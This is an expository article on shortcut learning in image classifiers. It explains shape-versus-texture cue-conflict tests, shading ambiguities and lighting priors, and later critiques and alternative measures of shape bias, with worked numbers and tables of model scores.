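# Shape, texture and lighting shortcuts in image models, and how to test for them

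## Shortcuts, and how shape, surface and light combine in an image

An image model is a program that learns from a large collection of pictures how to handle new ones. The most studied kind, the classifier, assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on pictures they held back from the same collection. That accuracy does not show what in the pictures led to the labels. A photograph of a dog contains an outline, a fur pattern, colours and shading, and any of these may be enough to get the label right. Vision researchers call each of these kinds of information a cue.

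A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual training and test images but fails when an incidental cue no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the source of the term, describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's overall rate of the illness. Testing it on more held-out scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the rule, because the token still went with the illness there. Shortcuts differ in this way from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training images but fails even on held-out images from the same source.

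Whether a cue is incidental depends on the task. Texture is a good cue for recognising honeycomb but a poor one for telling a cat from an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", so a tester has to state that rule before calling any cue a shortcut.

### The models and their training pictures

Most classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories of animals and objects. Researchers treat a high score on it as a sign that a classifier can recognize objects.

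A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over the image, each responding to a pattern within a small region, and later layers combine the responses over wider areas. ResNet50, a CNN with 50 layers, is the one usually tested. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares patches across the whole image from its first layer on, so even that layer can relate distant parts of an outline. Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from images together with text. Some measure how well a caption fits an image, while others take an image and a question and write an answer, so a tester can ask them whether a shaded disk looks like a bump or a dent.

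Image generators often use a process called diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to clean images and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it estimates. Diffusion can also produce other kinds of output. In *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) trained a small diffusion model to turn a shaded image into a map of surface directions. Each run starts from different noise, so the same ambiguous image can come out as a bump on one run and a dent on another.

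### Preference, sensitivity, reliance and priors

Much of the disagreement in the field comes from mistaking a measurement of one of these four model properties for a measurement of another.

To test whether a model prefers shape or texture, a tester can make images in which the two cues conflict, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and see which label the model gives. The results are usually summarized as shape bias, n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of images the model labels by shape and n_t is the number it labels by texture. Images that get any other label are excluded.

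That ratio doesn't measure how well the model recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with another that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, although the first rarely recognises either cue. They differ in sensitivity, meaning how well a model identifies the class from one cue alone.

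Reliance is how far accuracy falls when a cue is removed from otherwise normal images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured it by suppressing one cue at a time. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a smoothing filter removed much of the texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall arrangement, but only 28% when a finer grid also broke up the contours within small regions. They point out that a model may classify an image with conflicting cues by its texture because texture is more conspicuous there, yet depend little on texture in ordinary photographs. High sensitivity to a cue does not imply reliance on it either. A model that can recognise a teapot from its silhouette may lose almost no accuracy when the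 silhouette is removed, if it can also recognise the teapot from its glaze.

A prior is an existing assumption used to interpret an ambiguous image. People, animals and models all have priors. Unlike a cue, a prior is not part of the image, so filtering the image cannot remove it. Where a prior affects the interpretation depends on how a scene turns into pixels.

### From surface to pixel

A matte surface scatters light evenly, as plaster or chalk roughly does, and so looks equally bright from every side. For such a surface the brightness of a point follows a short formula:

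brightness = reflectance × max(0, n·l)

Reflectance, or albedo, is the fraction of incoming light that a surface reflects, close to 1 for white paint and close to 0 for soot. The surface direction n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the surface, and l is an arrow of length 1 that points towards the light. The product n·l, found by multiplying the arrows' matching components and adding the results, equals the cosine of the angle between them. A patch is therefore brightest when it faces the light directly and dims as it turns away, and the max(0, …) keeps it black once it faces away from the light. The formula assumes a light of strength 1 and leaves out gloss, shadows cast by one object on another, and light that bounces between surfaces.

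Shape enters the formula through n, paint through reflectance, and illumination through l, but each pixel records only their product. Texture can come from more than one of these factors. A zebra's stripes are changes in reflectance, while the pattern of bark or of a golf ball comes largely from small changes in n and so looks different when the light moves.

Recovering shape, surface and light from a single image is impossible without further assumptions. Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, illustrate this with a metaphor from Adelson and Pentland. A customer asks a workshop to build a scene that looks exactly like a given picture. The workshop's painter could do the whole job on a flat canvas, its sculptor with bent shapes alone, or its lighting designer with projectors alone. They could also share the work in endless ways, and a sensible manager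 picks the division that takes the least effort.

### The bump and the dent

Some of the alternatives are as cheap as each other. Let the axes of the picture run to the right, upwards and out towards the viewer. A white bump of reflectance 1 stands under a light that is in front of it and above, l = (0, 0.6, 0.8). On its lower flank the surface tilts downwards, with n = (0, −0.5, 1)/1.118, where the division brings the arrow to length 1. The brightness there is

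(−0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.118 = 0.447.

Now put a dent in place of the bump and move the light below it, l = (0, −0.6, 0.8). The same spot in the picture is now the lower wall of a hollow, which tilts upwards, n = (0, 0.5, 1)/1.118, and the brightness is

(0.5 × −0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.118 = 0.447.

The rest of the picture agrees as well, and the workshop's painter can match it on a flat board under a light from straight ahead:

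| Place in the picture | Bump, light from above | Dent, light from below | Reflectance the painter needs on a flat board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper flank | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Centre | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Lower flank | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

Turning the bump into a dent reverses the sign of every slope, and moving the light to the opposite side reverses the sign of its sideways components, so the two reversals cancel in n·l. *From Shading to Local Shape* (Xiong, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2013) works out what other ambiguities remain in shading. At a single point, brightness fixes only the angle between n and l, about 63 degrees for a value of 0.447 on a white surface, so n may lie anywhere on a cone around l. A small curved patch leaves far fewer possibilities. If its depth follows a quadratic formula and no part is in shadow, there is generally one possible shape when the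 light is known and four when it is unknown. The four form two pairs, each similar to the bump and dent.

Larger surfaces have their own ambiguity, called the bas-relief ambiguity. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille proved in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* that you can flatten or tilt a matte object in depth and still get exactly the same image, shadows included, if you adjust its reflectance and move the light to match.

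Han and colleagues note that all these results assume exactly matte surfaces and, mostly, perfectly uniform light, whereas in real scenes light bounces between surfaces and corners receive less of it. Such departures can give a viewer extra information. A cast shadow can also distinguish a surface from its reversal in depth once reflectance and the strength of the light are known, so testers have reason to keep cast shadows out of pictures they want to be ambiguous.

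Where nothing in the picture decides, the viewer must assume something about the light or about the relief. Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, put this in terms of probability. A shaded disk of the kind they used fits exactly two light directions, 180 degrees apart, one for the bump and one for the dent. If the bump requires light from above, the odds are

P(bump | image) / P(dent | image) = [P(bump) × P(light from above)] / [P(dent) × P(light from below)].

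Suppose a viewer assumes that bumps and dents are equally common and that overhead light is three times as likely as light from below. The odds are then 3 to 1 for a bump. A viewer who has no expectation about light but assumes that bumps are three times as common as dents arrives at the same odds. Turning the picture upside down tells these two viewers apart. A bump would now require light from below, so the viewer who expects overhead light switches to "dent", while the viewer who expects bumps still answers "bump".

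The ambiguity also occurs in real photographs. *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases* (Mazzilli and Schofield, 2013) includes a photograph of a physical hollow lit from below. It often looks like a bump lit from above, as expected if viewers assume that light comes from overhead, though not everyone does.

A strong surface pattern can make relief even harder to read from shading. *A Theory of Shape Reconstruction from Heat Conduction and Shading* (2026) tests an algorithm on simulated shapes painted with a checkerboard. When the contrast between the squares was high, the changes in paint obscured the changes in shading, and the algorithm could no longer tell whether the surface was raised or sunken, even though it was given the light's position. A model that fails to read relief on a boldly patterned object may therefore still be able to read shading on a plain one.

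### Why a classifier can leave the factors mixed

A program that reconstructs a scene must estimate all three factors. Barron and Malik's program searches for the reflectance R, shape Z and light L that have the highest combined probability, P(R) × P(Z) × P(L), among all the combinations that reproduce the picture exactly. Its priors assign higher probability to smooth surfaces, few paint colours and natural light. Training a classifier doesn't require estimating any of these factors. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label, and a correct label counts the same whether the network computed the object's shape or matched a pattern of pixels.

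Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network trained this way learns any feature that suffices, and that the usual measure of error encourages it to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They trained a plain three-layer, fully connected network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart equally well by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller. It learned to use location, and did no better than chance once the objects moved. A CNN could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. The shortcut a model takes therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

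The same can happen with light. Suppose a factory trains a classifier to tell rivets from rivet holes, and photographs everything under ceiling lamps, so that rivets are bright at the top and holes are bright at the bottom. The rule "bright at the top means rivet" then works on every picture from that factory, without any estimate of n or l. If the lamp were on the floor, a classifier using this rule would call each rivet a hole. It would behave like a model with a light-from-above prior, even though it might not represent light at all. A behavioural test can therefore show that a model answers as if the light came from overhead, but not that it represents the light.

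*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, showed that no measurement of an image can ignore lighting and still tell matte objects apart in general, because for any two images one can construct a single matte object that produces both under two simple lights. A classifier that copes well with changes of light must therefore rely on which objects and lights are probable in its training images. If those objects and lights vary enough, shape may be the easiest rule to learn and the network may separate shape, surface and light, but accuracy on held-out images does not reveal whether it has.

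### The questions for a tester

Tests that need only altered pictures and a list of labels come first, followed by tests that need control over the lighting, and then explanation. Each answer helps in interpreting the next.

1. When shape and texture indicate different classes, which does the model name, and how often does it name either?
2. How much accuracy does the model lose when one cue disappears, and how well does it do with one cue alone?
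3. If the model uses shape, does it use the whole outline and the arrangement of parts, or only fragments of contour?
4. Does the label stay the same when the light moves and the object does not?
5. When shading fits a bump and a dent equally well, which do people report and which does the model report, and does an assumption about light or one about relief decide the matter?
6. In the photographs that the model will actually meet, which textures and lighting conditions go with which labels, and do errors pile up where that pairing breaks?
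7. Did the training pictures, the design of the network or the training method produce the bias, and does a proposed remedy change the model's rule or only its score?
8. How does an assumption that a model has learned from image collections differ from one that a person or an animal has learned or inherited?

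## Setting shape against texture in one image

Until about 2018, most researchers thought that a CNN recognises an object by building it up from simpler features. Early layers would detect edges, later layers would combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers would combine the parts into a car. Visualisations of the filters in late layers supported this view, as they often showed object parts. Ritter and colleagues also found in 2017 that CNNs group objects by shape rather than by colour, as children do. The term "shape bias" comes from research on children. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) recounts that children from about the age of two who learn a name for a new object extend it to other things of the same shape. However, Ritter and colleagues compared shape with colour, so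 their result doesn't show whether CNNs prefer shape to texture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called the older view the shape hypothesis and collected results that did not fit it. CNNs could still classify pictures that had lost their overall shape but kept their texture, yet they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. Brendel and Bethge had built BagNets, versions of ResNet50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet using patches of 9 × 9 pixels, each less than a five-hundredth of the picture, had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 86.4% for patches of 33 × 33 pixels and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet50. These results suggested that small patches hold much of the information needed to classify ImageNet photographs, but left open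 whether an ordinary CNN, which is free to use the whole outline, also relies on small patches.

### Why both cues go into one image

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing cues from images. They showed people and four CNNs ordinary photographs, then grey versions, black silhouettes and drawings made by an edge detector. Both people and CNNs recognised nearly all the photographs and grey versions. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes, and fell even further behind on edge drawings. The CNNs may have needed the texture, but a network trained on photographs may also fail on a silhouette because its training data contained nothing like one. Testing with images that look more like photographs, but whose shape and texture indicate different classes, makes this second explanation less likely.

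The researchers chose 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). For each category they collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three of a texture, giving 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no such surface, so their "textures" were photographs of many bottles or clocks crowded together. The researchers kept only sources that all four CNNs classified correctly, which ruled out unrecognised sources as the reason a CNN failed on a combined image. For models tested later, this explanation is ruled out only if the tester checks the sources again.

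To combine two sources they used style transfer, a technique that relies on a CNN already trained to recognise objects. Let F_ip be the response of filter i at position p in one layer of that network. The responses, with their positions, represent the picture's content. Its style is a table of numbers called the Gram matrix:

G_ij = Σ_p F_ip × F_jp

Each entry measures how strongly filters i and j respond at the same places, summed over the whole picture. The sum discards where those places are, so the table describes elephant skin much better than an elephant's outline. The algorithm then gradually changes the pixels of a new image until its content is close to the cat photograph's and its Gram matrices are close to the elephant skin's. The result is a cat-shaped figure with wrinkled grey skin, on a background of the same skin.

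The 160 object photographs and 48 texture photographs can be combined into 7,680 pairs, too many to show one person in a session. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape class and texture class, 1,280 in all. On average, each object photograph appears in 8 of them and each texture photograph in about 27. In 80 images, the shape and texture come from the same class, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. Because these images contain no conflict, the researchers excluded them and calculated the score from the other 1,200.

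### Running the test on people and on models

Ten people each classified all 1,280 images, which took 47 minutes. Each trial showed a small square for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. (The main text of the paper gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but only the appendix's figure of 200 fits the stated total of 2.2 seconds.) The noise pattern limits feedback between brain areas that would otherwise continue after the image disappears, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process the image in a single forward pass. Participants were asked to choose the object they saw and told that no answer was right or wrong.

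A classifier trained on ImageNet assigns probabilities to 1,000 labels, such as "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant", so the tester has to map these to the 16 categories and ignore labels that belong to none of them. Tartaglini and colleagues describe this step as averaging, with the score for "elephant" being the mean of the probabilities for the Indian and the African elephant. Burgert and colleagues added the probabilities instead in their own experiment on removed cues.

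Whether the class probabilities in each category are summed or averaged can change the model's answer. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds and very few elephant classes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 breeds a probability of 0.004 and each of two elephant classes 0.1. Summing favors "dog" by 0.4 to 0.2, while averaging favors "elephant" by 0.1 to 0.004. Anyone comparing scores from two papers should check that both used the same rule.

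### Counting the answers

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, n_s / (n_s + n_t). Suppose a model classifies 1,280 images and names the shape in 300, the texture in 500 and neither in 480. Its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 500) = 0.375, but this score uses only 800 images, or 62.5% of the set. If the tester drops 80 images that have no conflict between shape and texture, and the counts stay at 300 and 500, the score is still 0.375 but covers 66.7% of the remaining images. A useful report therefore gives both the shape bias and the share of images used to calculate it.

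The score also varies by chance. If the 800 scored images were independent, the 95% margin around 0.375 would be about ±0.034, and the true margin is probably wider because the images reuse the same few sources. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that they really differ.

The score also depends on how the answers are averaged. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but reports the median of the category scores. Suppose a model gives 90 shape and 10 texture answers for cats, 10 and 40 for clocks, and 5 and 45 for bottles. Pooling all the answers gives 105 / 200 = 0.525, which would make the model look balanced. The category scores are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0.2, and the median would make the same model look strongly texture-biased.

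### The first results

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, the oldest of the four networks. On the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. Deeper, wider and more compact CNNs also favoured texture, as did a CNN trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, so the preference was not due solely to ImageNet or to one network.

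In one control experiment, people told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as before, which suggests that they use shape by default. This preference is hard to suppress. In a second control experiment, people told to ignore shape and name the texture still chose the shape in roughly 70% of scored answers, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024).

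In a third control, Geirhos and colleagues used no style transfer and instead cut the texture photographs to the silhouettes of objects, leaving the background white. People still favoured shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly. Still, the difference suggests that the size of the bias depends on how the images are made. Tartaglini and colleagues followed this up by fading out the background texture, which raised every model's shape bias.

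Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet classify by local texture rather than whole shape. Their experiment is strong evidence that these CNNs follow texture when the two cues conflict in stylised images. It doesn't establish that they depend on texture in ordinary photographs, and Burgert and colleagues found evidence against this when they removed cues from images.

### How the score rose after 2018

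Not all image models score this low. In 2021 several groups found that vision transformers were more inclined towards shape than CNNs, as Gavrikov and colleagues report in a review. Other research that year tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions, and found that training on captions raised the shape bias of transformers further, but not that of CNNs. Testing CLIP doesn't require mapping 1,000 labels to the 16 categories, because the tester supplies the category names as text and takes the one that best fits the image. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version, has a shape bias of about 60%.

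By 2023 the best discriminative model, meaning one trained to tell classes apart, was ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters, which scored 87%. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported higher scores for models designed to generate images. To use a diffusion model as a classifier, the tester adds noise to the test image and has the network estimate that noise once for each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a clock". The caption that gives the smallest error is the answer. Two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, scored 99% and 93%. Parti, which generates images piece by piece, scored 92%. All three scores were within the range for individual people in the original experiment, 92% to 99%.

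Gavrikov and colleagues applied the test to VLMs that answer in words. They showed each image with the 16 categories as lettered options and asked which one described it best. In a second version, they asked for a short caption and used a language-processing model to find the closest category. Shape bias averaged 61.6% with options and 63.9% with captions across the models that could do both, though the two versions differed by as much as ten points for individual models.

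| System | Year of the score | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2018 | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet (CNN) | 2018 | 42.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet (CNN) | 2018 | 31.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 2018 | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 2018 | 17.2% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Imagen (generator) | 2023 | 99% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |
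| Stable Diffusion (generator) | 2023 | 93% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |
| Parti (generator) | 2023 | 92% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (images and captions) | 2024 | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B (VLM) | 2024 | 73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision (VLM) | 2024 | 64.1% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
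| GPT-4V preview (VLM) | 2024 | 47.9% | Gavrikov and colleagues |

The VLMs in the table date from 2023 and early 2024. Google and OpenAI have since replaced theirs several times, so the scores are not a guide to current products.

A VLM passes the output of an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues compared VLMs with their own encoders and found that the VLMs' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. In three VLMs whose probabilities they could inspect, nearly all the probability went to one option. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture classes were the two most likely options in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder's output evidently contained information about both cues, and the language model discarded most of the information about one. Wording the question to favour texture or shape shifts the bias somewhat, but not completely.

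### Scores from 2026

Before classifying a picture, the image generator Imagen shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels, which blurs away fine texture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this blur alone could produce Imagen's high shape-bias score. The researchers used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available relative of CLIP with a shape bias of 0.60, and changed only the test images. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised the score to 0.91. A moderate blur raised it to 0.96, equal to the human average. A slightly stronger blur gave a standard ResNet101 a score of 0.80.

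None of these models learned anything new. The blur removed texture before they could use it, so a high score doesn't have to come from a better grasp of shape or from training to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues show that low resolution is enough to produce a score like Imagen's, but not that generative training has no effect.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated that effect by training eleven networks with the same design and data, varying only the mix of two goals: predicting an image's label and modelling which images are probable. Shape bias came closest to the human figure at an intermediate mix, not in the purely generative network. The training goal does matter, but "generative models see shape as people do" is too simple a summary of the 2023 scores.

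Other work from 2026 applies the test to new training methods. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet34 on ordinary photographs both to give the right labels and to match the outputs of a network trained on event-camera recordings. Event cameras register only changes in brightness, so they pick up edges well. The ResNet34's classifications shifted substantially towards the human pattern, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in image encoders trained using language. It used its own conflicting images, made from a reduced version of ImageNet, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the table.

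Not all newer models are free of the bias. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models on the original images and found no consistent preference for shape. The scores of two models did not differ significantly from an even split.

### What a high score supports

A shape bias of 0.9 indicates that, in images of this kind, another class's texture seldom overrides the shape. Even that conclusion is weak if the model named neither class in most images.

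The ratio alone hides how often the model recognised the shape, but multiplying it by the share of images scored gives the proportion of all conflicting images in which the model named the shape. These are the figures for four of the VLMs that Gavrikov and colleagues tested with lettered options:

| Model | Shape bias | Images scored | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 53.3% | 18.9% |
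| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 61.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4V preview | 47.9% | 69.8% | 33.4% | 36.3% |

InternVL-Chat named the correct shape more often than InstructBLIP, but InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias because it named the texture less often. GPT-4V's coverage is low partly because it declined to answer about a tenth of the questions.

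A model that scores higher after training doesn't necessarily recognise shape better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing background texture from the test images raised the scores of unaltered models as much as training on stylised pictures raised scores on the original images.

A human-level score is not evidence of human-like vision either. Wolff and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what chance would produce:

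κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model can match the human preference for shape and still make errors on different images than people do. The statistic κ measures how much two observers agree beyond chance, where agreeing means both are right or both are wrong on an image. Two observers who are each right on 75% of images would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them by chance. If they in fact agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.33. Across 17 experiments with altered images, the average κ was 0.43 between people and 0.31 between Imagen and people, although Imagen's shape bias slightly exceeds theirs. With blurred images, OpenCLIP reached 0.37, still below the average between people.

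Showing that a network prefers one of two conflicting cues does not establish that it relies on either. Kihara and colleagues acknowledge this limit, claiming only that the network's preference shifted towards shape, not that its reliance on texture was strictly reduced.

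## Correcting the faults of the cue-conflict score

Since 2022, several groups have argued that the cue-conflict test produces part of the gap in scores between people and CNNs. Their objections concern the pictures, the way people answer, and the way testers count the answers.

### Textures that carry outlines and colour

The test relies on style transfer adding only texture to the shape. Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer also copies colours and pieces of contours from the texture image. In one of their examples, a boat has the "texture" of chairs, and a model that answers "chair" may have recognised the shapes of chair parts.

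Part of this dispute is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outline of each bottle as local shape. If a model answers "bottle", that is evidence that it relies on texture under the first definition, but partly evidence that it relies on shape under the second.

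Kim and colleagues looked for the leak by comparing classes. If cue-conflict images conveyed whole shapes, the classes that models most often identify by shape in those images should also be the ones they recognise best as silhouettes. The class ranking on cue-conflict images matched the ranking on edge drawings but not the ranking on silhouettes. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape pictures, which suggests that the textures contain some shape. This is weak evidence alone, because classes that are easy to recognise in any form would produce the same correlation.

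Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%, so people in the original experiment may have preferred shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures. Style transfer does not let the tester control the strength of each cue. In one picture, an elephant texture hides a keyboard almost completely.

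### Texture spread over the background

Style transfer also applies the texture to the background, so an airplane with a clock texture appears against a sky with the same texture. A CNN combines evidence from all positions in the image, including the background. If the object fills a quarter of the image, the texture covers four times the area it would if it were confined to the object.

Tartaglini and colleagues removed the background texture by laying white over everything outside the object's silhouette, in six steps from fully transparent to fully opaque. They also replaced the class labels with a comparison used in experiments with children. A child learns a made-up name for an object and then chooses which of two others has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a network, the tester takes the list of numbers that each picture produces in the layer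 before the output, and measures how similar two such lists a and b are:

cosine similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|)

If the first picture has a similarity of 0.71 to the shape match and 0.64 to the texture match, the trial counts as a shape choice. The tester discards no trials, so chance is 50%. But a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels chose shape in only 2% of trials with the full background, but slightly more often than texture with a white background. Vision transformers, including CLIP, chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials, as did a CNN trained on video from a camera worn by a young child. A ResNet50 trained without labels chose shape in nearly 100%.

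An untrained ResNet50 also strongly favoured shape, which suggested that the networks might only be detecting overlapping pixels. The researchers therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions, and all the models still chose shape more often than texture. However, the shape match always came from the same source photograph as the first picture, so a network could choose it without recognising the shape that different cats have in common.

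A last experiment combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures. With the shapes in random positions, the untrained ResNet50 fell to about chance, while the trained ResNet50, vision transformer and CLIP all chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts. Preferences for shape were weaker than with familiar objects, and some models preferred texture when the shapes were large.

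In an earlier test, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture photographs to the outline of an object and placed them on a white background, and CNNs still favoured texture. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that this cutting removes the contours inside the object and can include recognisable parts of another object. Fading the background of a stylised picture keeps the inner contours. The background explains much of ResNet50's preference for texture, but not the whole difference between ResNet50 and people, who chose shape even with the background in place.

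### Icons on the answer screen

In the original experiment, people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both suspect that these icons encouraged people to answer by shape, especially when they recognised both cues and did not know which to report.

The control experiment partly answers this, because participants were told to identify the texture and still mostly chose shape. But they used the same icons, so some may have matched the outline in the picture to the outline of an icon. Repeating the experiment with words in place of icons would test this. Burgert and colleagues used an alphabetical grid of words, with an extra button for "not clear", but their pictures contained no conflicting cues, so their results can't show how far words would lower the original 95.9%.

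### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues presented an alternative to the cue-conflict score at NeurIPS 2025. They altered ordinary photographs and measured how much of a model's original accuracy remained.

To disrupt global shape, they cut each 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which were about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a wheel or a head. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

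For texture they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour's weight is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−c² / 2σ_c²)

where d is its distance and c its difference in colour. The researchers set σ_c to 170. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, the second factor is 0.99 for a neighbour that differs by 20 and 0.50 for one that differs by 200. The filter therefore smooths faint ripples in fur almost as an ordinary blur would, but softens strong edges less.

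A check of the shape and texture alterations used 800 ImageNet photographs. The texture score was based on two measures of fine detail, contrast within small windows and the share of the picture's energy in rapid changes of brightness. The shape score was based on two comparisons of edges and brightness gradients. A value of 1 means no measured loss.

| Alteration | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
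| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter gave the best compromise between removing texture and keeping shape. These measures use grey images, so they can't validate the removal of colour, but converting an image to grey removes its colour by definition. The researchers also capped the scores at 1 so that the texture score would not register any fine detail added by the seams between shuffled pieces.

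The seams could confuse a model even if it did not need the contours that shuffling destroys. As a control, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, a ResNet50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy when only the seams were added and 7% when the picture was shuffled, so the seams do considerable harm but don't account for the whole effect of shuffling.

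Burgert and colleagues compared models with people on 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories in the original experiment. Twenty people saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds. A model's answer counted as correct if the model gave the right category a total probability above 0.5.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
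| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up local shape hurt performance the most for people and for every model. They differed mainly in how far their performance fell. CLIP came closest to people, while the ordinary vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet50 with modern training. Counting the most probable category as the answer, with no threshold, raised the basic ResNet50's score from 28% to 36% but hardly changed the overall pattern.

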